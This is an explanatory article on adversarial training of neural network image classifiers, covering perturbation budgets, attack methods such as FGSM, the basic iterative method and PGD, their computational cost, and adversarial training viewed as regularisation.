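# Adversarial training of neural networks: fixed perturbation budgets and vulnerability to iterative attacks

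## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is a method of training a neural network on inputs deliberately altered to make that network fail. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too slight for a person comparing the two pictures to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs. They added a faint computed pattern to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had classified correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper as an ostrich. They also tried training on altered images, but this was slow because each image needed its own lengthy search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made it practical a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial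 Examples*, by showing how to compute an altered image from a single gradient.

Neural networks are much more vulnerable to computed perturbations than to random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until the images were hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. Computed perturbations with about a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced it to zero.

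### The classifier, its loss and two gradients

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, x, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on a large set of internal numbers, the network's weights or parameters θ. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. Cross-entropy rises from zero without limit as that probability falls from one towards zero.

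Ordinary training lowers the loss by changing the weights θ while leaving the images unchanged. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as one weight increases. The program then moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient.

In an attack, the attacker holds the weights θ fixed and searches over the input x instead (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*). The attacker changes x in the direction that increases the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to x, which has one entry per pixel value. Backpropagation computes this gradient, as it does the weight gradient in training.

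Strictly, an adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the network misclassifies it. An altered image that the network still classifies correctly is a failed attempt, even if the change raised the loss. Usage in the literature is looser. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses "adversarial image" for the output of any attack, and adds "misclassified" only when the network gets it wrong.

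### The perturbation budget

A "slight" change to an input has to be defined by a numerical limit. Without one, an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and the network would be right to change its answer.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Most later researchers fix a maximum size for the change in advance, called the perturbation budget ε, and ask whether any change within that budget fools the network. The ε-ball around an image x is the set of images that differ from x by a change δ of size at most ε. Its shape depends on how one measures the size of δ.

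The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may independently move every value in the image up or down by as much as ε, so the "ball" of allowed perturbations is a box. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits the total change across the image.

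ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow quite different attacks. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by 8/255 at once, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. That exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget for such images, 0.5, which allows a shift of only about 2.3/255 per value when spread evenly. But an attacker with this ℓ2 budget can instead change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

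Goodfellow and colleagues justified the ℓ∞ bound by the precision of digital images. These often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, which a sensible classifier should also ignore. Most budgets in use are larger than 1/255, so they need another justification. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard of robust networks, gives the usual one, which is that the budget should be small enough to keep the true label the same everywhere inside the ball.

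Real attackers do not have to stay within a perturbation budget, and a network that resists small ℓ∞ changes may still fail against a rotated image or a sticker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this way of limiting the attacker "highly limited", but they defend it because a network that fails against small ℓ∞ changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

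### Three ways of writing ε

Papers write the same budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. The first is in pixel levels on the 0-to-255 scale of an 8-bit image, the convention Kurakin and colleagues use. The other two are for pixel values divided by 255, which run from 0 to 1.

| Pixel levels (0 to 255) | As a fraction | As a decimal (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/255 | 0.0078 |
| 4 | 4/255 | 0.0157 |
| 8 | 8/255 | 0.0314, often cut to 0.031 |
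| 16 | 16/255 | 0.0627 |
| 76.5 | 76.5/255 | 0.3 |

Mixing up the pixel scales leads to bad mistakes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 0.3 for digits, on a 0–1 scale, and ε = 8 for colour images, on a 0–255 scale. A reader who missed the change of scale would think the colour-image budget was 27 times the digit budget, when it is only about a tenth as large. A survey, *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), has a results table that lists ε values of 0.25, 8, 8/256 and 8/255 in a single column that doesn't mark which scale applies.

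Rounding 8/255 down to 0.031 is harmless by comparison. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the widely used training method TRADES, uses 0.031 for both training and testing. That is 7.9 pixel levels, about 1% less than 8.

Preprocessing makes ε even easier to misread, because many networks rescale their inputs again before the first layer. The best-known picture in the field, a panda that the network GoogLeNet classifies as a gibbon, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues and has ε = 0.007. This corresponds to one pixel level because GoogLeNet's own conversion stretches the range, whereas multiplying by 255 would give nearly two. The same paper's ε of 0.1 on colour images also applies to preprocessed data, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so multiplying it by 255 does not recover pixel levels.

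### Datasets and their usual budgets

Three collections of labelled images supply most of the numbers in this literature.

- **MNIST**: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, sometimes 0.1.
- **CIFAR-10**: small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 10,000 test images. The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.
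- **ImageNet**: larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 validation images that serve as the test set. RobustBench uses 4/255 in ℓ∞; Kurakin and colleagues went up to 16/255.

The MNIST budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. MNIST can tolerate a larger budget because nearly every pixel is either black or white, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits easily after changes of about that size. Robust accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable because the tasks are so different.

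These budgets have hardly changed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still tests at 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, attacks take so much computation that evaluators often use only a sample of the images. Both *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) use 1,000 images, so one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to ten images.

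### The training goal and the basic loop

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on images as they come. Nothing in that goal mentions an attacker, so there is no particular reason to expect the result to withstand one. Mądry and colleagues wrote the attacker into the goal:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

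Here 𝔼 is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss for one image and a fixed network. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. The attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Replacing the maximum with an average over random perturbations gives training with noise, which is a much weaker requirement.

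The formula is attractive because a small inner maximum guarantees that no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image. With cross-entropy, if the highest loss anywhere in the ball is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the true class has more than half the probability throughout it.

For a large network, nobody can exactly compute the inner maximum, which is the highest loss within the perturbation budget, so the training program runs an attack and uses the highest loss it finds. If the attack finds a loss of 0.1, the true maximum is at least 0.1 but could be 5. A network can therefore do very well on its training objective because the attack used in training is weak.

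In practice adversarial training is a loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled images from the training set.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run an attack on those images against the network in its current state.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Go back to step 1 with the next batch.

Step 2 has to run again after every weight update, because the update changes which perturbations are harmful. It may compute one gradient per image (a single-step attack) or many (an iterative attack), and it accounts for most of the method's computation. Step 3 keeps the original label on the assumption that the budget is too small to change what the image shows.

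Recipes also differ in how they combine clean and altered images. Mądry and colleagues trained on altered images only. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with altered versions, while Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and altered versions of each image equal weight in the loss.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attack behind the number

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy should be the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget, which is how Croce and colleagues define it. Computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for very shallow networks, so researchers report the share of test images still classified correctly after a particular attack.

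Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value. A successful attack proves that the network fails on that image, but an unsuccessful one may have missed a permitted perturbation that would work. Weaker attacks therefore make the network look more robust. Certified methods count only images for which a verifier proves that no permitted perturbation succeeds, so they give a lower bound, which is often very loose.

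Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, but definitions vary on what else is available. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker see the network's outputs, and some threat models also allow access to the training data. A transfer attack is a black-box attack that needs no access to the target network. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes they also work on the target.

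Adversarial examples computed against one model often fool others, though how often varies by model. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations against a linear classifier on MNIST that fooled a second linear classifier on 87.1% of the images, but a network built on an autoencoder on only 9.8%. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing as the standard, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the network, because a network that withstands such an attacker also withstands one with less knowledge, while the reverse does not hold.

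The measured robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues varies with the attack. Its clean accuracy is 87.3%. Every row uses the same network and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transfer from an ordinarily trained copy, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| White-box, single step | 56.1% |
| White-box, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 45.8% |

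One could truthfully describe this network as 86% robust at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Even with white-box access, robust accuracy depends on the attack. A TRADES network with 84.92% clean accuracy keeps 81.58% under one white-box attack and 56.43% under another, both at a budget of 0.031.

The budget can change robust accuracy as much as the attack can, so a reported figure is meaningful only if both are stated. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. If the attacker can shift every pixel by half the range, every image can become the same flat grey, and no classifier can tell them apart. Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 under a single-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues cite the grey image as proof that this figure was due to the attack rather than the network.

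Most current papers report both clean and robust accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under a single-step attack and several iterative ones at 8/255, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench also ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the July 2026 tally by Bunzel (2026), *VanillaBench*, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The 98 networks on that list average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, while the best network with no defence reaches 99.5% on clean images.

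## How adversarial examples are computed and what each method costs

The search Szegedy and colleagues ran for each image took seconds or longer. The attacks that replaced it in training need only one or a few gradients per image.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues started from an image x and a wrong label l, and asked for the closest image that the network would label l. With f for the network's predicted label and n for the number of pixel values, the problem is

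$$\min_{r} \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

The second condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

The first condition gives an optimiser very little to work with. The predicted label stays the same until the image crosses into the region of another class, so there is no slope to follow on the way. Szegedy and colleagues therefore dropped the condition and added the loss for the target label to the quantity they were minimising:

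$$\min_{r} \; c\,|r| + L(\theta, x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

Lowering this loss makes the target label more probable. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. If c is very large, the best r is zero and the attack fails, while if c is very small, the optimiser reaches the target label but changes the image more than it needs to. The attacker wants the largest c at which the attack still succeeds, but doesn't know it beforehand and so has to solve the problem repeatedly with different values of c.

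For each c, Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The penalty method would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't, so the result is only an approximation.

It is easy to get the role of c backwards. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they searched for the minimum c, but in their formula c multiplies the size of the change, so the best value is the largest one that still works. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, put their constant C in front of the loss instead, and so they do want the smallest value that works. They find it as follows:

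1. Start with a tiny C and double it until the attack succeeds.
2. Take that value as the upper bound and zero as the lower bound. At C = 0 the attack always fails, because the best change is no change.
3. Run the attack at the midpoint. After a success, the midpoint becomes the upper bound; after a failure, the lower bound.
4. Repeat step 3 until the bounds nearly meet, and return the last successful image.

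Every trial in this search is a complete L-BFGS run of up to 150 iterations. Tabacof and Valle speed up each run by starting it from the perturbation that the previous run found.

The procedure also needs a target label. To find the smallest change that leads to any wrong label, an attacker would have to repeat the search for each of the nine wrong labels on MNIST, or each of the 999 on ImageNet. Tabacof and Valle thought this would take too much computation on ImageNet, so they picked target labels at random.

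### Why L-BFGS was too slow for training

If the search tries ten values of C and every run uses its full 150 iterations, one image takes 1,500 iterations. Each iteration needs at least one forward pass, which computes the scores and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Ordinary training uses only one forward and one backward pass each time it processes an image. The training program would also have to repeat the search every time it returned to the same image, because the weights would have changed.

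*DeepFool* (2015) reports attack times measured on a laptop without GPU acceleration. The L-BFGS attack took more than 2 seconds per image on a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network. The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, took 10 and 180 milliseconds on the same networks. On another MNIST network, L-BFGS took over 4 seconds per image and the single-step attack took 20 milliseconds. At those rates, attacking the 60,000 MNIST training images once would take nearly three days with L-BFGS and 20 minutes with the single-step attack. A GPU would shorten both times, but a 200-fold difference would still matter when training passes over the data dozens of times.

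Szegedy and colleagues worked around the problem on MNIST by keeping a pool of adversarial examples, mixing it into the training set, and replacing a random part of it as training went on. Most of the examples in the pool were computed against older versions of the network.

The L-BFGS attack was slow because it ran a long optimisation many times over, not because it looked for the smallest change. The attack that *DeepFool* introduced also looks for the smallest change, but it treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats this until the label changes. It usually needs fewer than three rounds, and it took between 50 milliseconds and 1.1 seconds per image on the laptop.

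The L-BFGS attack has no perturbation budget, and the size of the change it makes varies from image to image. Szegedy and colleagues reported an average root-mean-square change of 0.0065 on a 0–1 scale, or about 1.7 pixel levels, for 64 AlexNet images. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fixed budget a year later with the fast gradient sign method.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues came to their method by asking why adversarial examples exist. They argued that even a linear classifier is vulnerable to them if its input has enough dimensions, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

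A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score w·x. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose the change to each pixel separately, so the largest possible increase comes from moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w\cdot\eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

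Here m is the mean absolute weight. No pixel moves by more than ε, but the effects all add up in the same direction.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, each pixel contributes 0.0125 on average, and together they shift the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. In logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 9.8 changes the odds by a factor of about 18,000. If the classifier had given the correct class a probability of 99%, that probability would drop to about 0.5%.

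Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most contributions cancel. The typical shift is then 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, which is 28 times smaller than the adversarial shift.

The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels only if the average weight stays the same, and a network with more inputs may well have smaller weights. The box constraint also reduces the shift, because a pixel already at 0 cannot go lower. On near-binary images such as MNIST digits, this could remove about half of the 9.8, but the remainder would still change the odds by a factor of more than a hundred.

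Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a logistic regression model that distinguishes threes from sevens. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed at ε = 0.25. They then argued that deep networks behave in much the same way, because designers choose components that are linear or nearly linear over most of their range to make training easier. If so, a perturbation that assumes linearity should also work on them. It caused an error rate of 89.4% at the same ε on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. This is good evidence that the loss is roughly linear near most images, but it doesn't show that the loss is linear across the whole ball.

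### FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same reasoning to the loss of any network. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget. This gives

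$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. If the gradient is 0.3 at one pixel and −0.002 at another, FGSM raises the first by ε and lowers the second by ε, although the second affects the loss 150 times less. Under an ℓ∞ budget, changing the second pixel by the full ε doesn't reduce how far the first can move, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. In the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

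For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the ball, because the score is linear and the loss always rises as the score for the true class falls. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates that perturbation, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows. Kurakin and colleagues report that FGSM causes error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 pixel levels. If the loss were linear over that range, a budget sixteen times larger should do much more damage.

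Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM was designed to be fast and does not produce minimal perturbations. In the *DeepFool* experiments on four small networks, FGSM needed an ℓ∞ change of 0.024 to 0.26 to fool the networks on 90% of the images, while the DeepFool attack needed an average of 0.008 to 0.10. FGSM's changes were about two to three times larger, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM because it compares the budget needed for 90% of the images with an average over all of them.

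### The least-likely-class variant

FGSM raises the loss for the true label and leaves open which wrong label the network ends up with. An attacker can instead pick a target class and lower the loss for that class, which turns the plus sign into a minus:

$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big), \qquad y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \, p(y \mid x)$$

Here y_LL is the class the network gives the lowest probability for the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues call this attack "step l.l.", short for one-step least likely class, and the version with a randomly chosen target "step rnd." Neither attack uses the true label, which matters in training.

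Step l.l. takes the same amount of computation as FGSM. The forward pass already gives the probabilities of all the classes, so the program can identify the least likely one before the backward pass.

### The basic iterative method

A single full-size step can overshoot. Suppose one pixel has a budget of 8 levels, and moving it by δ raises the loss by δ − δ²/8. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel by the full 8 levels, where the rise is 8 − 8 = 0. The loss is highest at δ = 4, where the rise is 2. An attacker who moves one level at a time and checks the slope after every move stops at 4.

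The basic iterative method does this for all the pixels at once:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

Each iteration computes a new gradient at the current image xₜ, moves every pixel by the step size α, and clips the result. If a pixel is more than ε from its original value, clipping resets it to the nearest allowed value. Without clipping, a pixel could change by as much as α times the number of steps.

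The step size α determines how closely the attack follows the loss. In the one-pixel example, steps of 3 would move the pixel back and forth between 3 and 6 without landing on 4. Very small steps avoid this, but the attack may end before the pixel reaches the edge of the ball. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 pixel level and the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations (5 at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16). This gives every pixel enough steps to reach the edge, with a few left over for changing direction.

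They also ran the least-likely-class attack this way, replacing the true label with y_LL and the plus sign with a minus sign. More than 99% of the resulting images fooled an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, compared with 63% to 69% for FGSM.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack that Mądry and colleagues used, projected gradient descent (PGD), has nearly the same update rule:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\big)$$

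𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, this is the same clipping used in the basic iterative method. For an ℓ2 ball, the projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε. Despite "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to gradient descent on the negative loss.

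The basic iterative method starts at the clean image, whereas PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball, obtained by adding noise between −ε and ε to every pixel. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest held in 2017, calls the name PGD confusing because the two attacks are otherwise the same. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already added a random step before FGSM.

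A random start moves the attack away from the clean image, where the gradient may be misleading. It also lets an evaluator run the attack several times from different points and keep the most harmful result. In training, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once per image in each batch, because each image got a new random start the next time it appeared.

The step size times the number of steps limits how far an attack can move a pixel within the budget. On CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used 7 steps of 2 pixel levels with a budget of 8. The steps add up to 14 levels, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the ball can get most of the way across its width of 16. On MNIST, the paper used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. A pixel can move up to 0.4, which is enough to reach either edge from the middle but not to cross the full width of 0.6.

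PGD uses a fixed budget, so testing a network at many perturbation sizes requires a separate run for each ε. A minimal-perturbation attack only has to run once per image, because it succeeds at every budget at least as large as the perturbation it finds. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a very long PGD attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images took about 18 hours for each budget, while Carlini and Wagner's minimal-perturbation attack took 55 hours for all of them. PGD was therefore slower when testing four or more budgets.

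### Counting forward and backward passes

The simplest measure of computation is the number of forward-backward passes per batch. Ordinary training needs one, for the weight update. FGSM training needs two, one to compute the perturbation and one to update the weights on the altered images. N-step PGD training needs N + 1. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) both give this count. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) likewise equates an epoch (one run through the training set) of FGSM training with two ordinary epochs, but rounds N + 1 down to N for PGD.

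The count overstates the computation needed for the attack, because an attack step does less work than a weight update. A backward pass normally computes two sets of gradients, one that carries the error back through the layers and one for the weights, and each takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. An ordinary training step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. An attack step needs no weight gradients, so it takes about as much as two. With N attack steps, the total is equivalent to 2N + 3 forward passes instead of 3.

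| Training method | Passes per batch | Arithmetic relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM or step l.l. | 2 | 1.7 |
| PGD, 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 8 | 5.7 |
| Basic iterative method, 20 steps (ε = 16) | 21 | 14.3 |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) | 41 | 27.7 |
| L-BFGS, ten values of C at 150 iterations | at least 1,501 | at least 1,001 |

These figures assume that the program attacks every image in the batch and trains only on the altered versions. Kurakin and colleagues altered half of each batch, which reduces single-step training to about one and a half passes. Other training losses require more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that a training step with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, which uses both the clean and the altered image, takes about 27 forward passes, or nine times as many as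 an ordinary step. The attack accounts for 20 of the 27. The same arithmetic holds for language models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) estimates that an attack step takes four operations per parameter and token, compared with the usual six for a full training step.

Measured running time also grows linearly with the number of PGD steps, at a rate that depends on the hardware and the network. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, found that each extra PGD step on a small MNIST network added about half the time of an ordinary epoch. They also note that the steps must run one after another, since each needs the perturbation from the step before. More processors can handle more images at once but can't run the steps of one attack in parallel.

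Evaluators can use far more steps because they attack a finished network only once. In their strongest MNIST test, Mądry and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starts, or 2,000 gradients per image, which is more than in the L-BFGS example above. After training, a robust network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

Shafahi and colleagues avoid the N + 1 passes by using each backward pass twice. The pass that computes the weight gradients can also produce the image gradient with almost no extra computation, so they update the weights and the perturbation together. This allows only one attack step per weight update. To give each image several steps, they train on the same batch several times in a row and reduce the number of epochs by the same factor, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training.

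## Adversarial training as regularisation

A network overfits when it does much better on its training images than on new ones. Regularisation is any change to training that narrows this gap. Weight decay adds a term to the loss that penalises large weights, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The researchers who first experimented with adversarial training treated it as another regulariser and judged it largely by the trained network's error rate on clean images.

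### Lower error on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the test digits with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. With weight decay and a pool of adversarial examples, the error fell below 1.2%. On the 10,000 test digits, that is about 40 fewer errors than with weight decay alone and about ten fewer than with dropout. A difference of ten errors is too small to rank adversarial training above dropout.

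The improvement appeared only when Szegedy and colleagues also computed adversarial perturbations of the hidden layers' outputs. They kept a separate pool of these perturbations for each layer and used it to train the layers above. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues usually found it better to perturb only the input. Their result probably differs from that of Szegedy and colleagues because the networks used different types of unit. Szegedy and colleagues used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. A network with unbounded units can make its hidden values so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer matters, and this happened when Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers.

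Their training loss gives equal weight to the clean image and its FGSM version:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta,x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

They chose the equal weighting as a first guess and didn't tune it. With ε = 0.25, this loss reduced the test error of a maxout network from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network already used dropout, so the gain was in addition to dropout's, but it again amounts to only ten fewer misclassified digits.

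A larger network gives better evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues increased the number of units per layer from 240 to 1,600. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%, worse than the smaller network. With adversarial training, four runs reached 0.77% and a fifth 0.83%, an average of 0.782%, or about 36 fewer mistakes than without it. They described this as the best published result for methods that ignore the layout of the pixels, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

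Adversarial training also reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the FGSM examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

### Random noise as a control

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps simply because it shows the network more varied images. They trained maxout networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations. The error on FGSM examples was 86.2% when they added or subtracted ε at random for each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew the noise uniformly between −ε and ε. The network trained without noise had an error of 89.4%, so the noise gave almost no protection.

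The random changes mostly cancel out, as they do with a linear classifier, and some noisy images are easier to classify than the originals. However, the two error rates measure robustness; for clean error, Goodfellow and colleagues report only that noise did not reproduce the regularising effect.

Kurakin and colleagues ran a similar control on ImageNet, training networks with two kinds of random noise. These networks reached 76.5% and 76.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 76.8% for an ordinarily trained network. Against FGSM with a perturbation of 16 pixel levels, they scored 32.7% and 31.8%, below the ordinary network's 36.7%.

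Another control used images of pure noise, which belong to no class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it no longer confidently classified any of them as a digit. This did not significantly reduce its error on real digits, so correcting a flaw in a network does not always regularise it.

### The logistic case and L1 weight decay

For logistic regression, the worst-case loss has an exact formula that can be compared with weight decay. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model give class +1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence in it. The loss on one example is ζ(−m), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

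As for any linear classifier, the worst perturbation follows the signs of the weights. Here it is δ = −yε sign(w), which reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Since ζ always increases with its argument, the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \zeta\big(-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\big) = \zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with y outside the bracket: ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)). This is correct for y = +1, but for y = −1 it becomes ζ(w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁), which is lower than the clean loss, although an adversarial perturbation should raise it. The error comes from taking the sign of the gradient to be −sign(w), when it is −y sign(w).

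L1 weight decay also uses ‖w‖₁, but adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, outside ζ. For w = (2, −1, 0.5), ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 can reduce any margin by 0.35. The table compares examples with margins 1 and 10, with the weight decay coefficient λ also set to 0.1.

| | Margin 1 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.313 | 0.000045 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.420 | 0.000064 |
| Increase caused by the attack | 0.107 | 0.000019 |
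| Increase caused by L1 weight decay | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The attack reduces both margins by 0.35, but it raises the loss about 5,600 times more at margin 1 than at margin 10. At margin 10 the model is so confident that the reduction barely changes the loss. Weight decay adds 0.35 to the loss in both cases because it does not depend on the example.

Adversarial training therefore doesn't necessarily keep weights small. If training multiplies w and b by ten, the example's margin rises from 1 to 10, the attacker can reduce it by 3.5, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.42 to 0.0015. L1 weight decay would add 3.5 to the loss, ten times as much as before.

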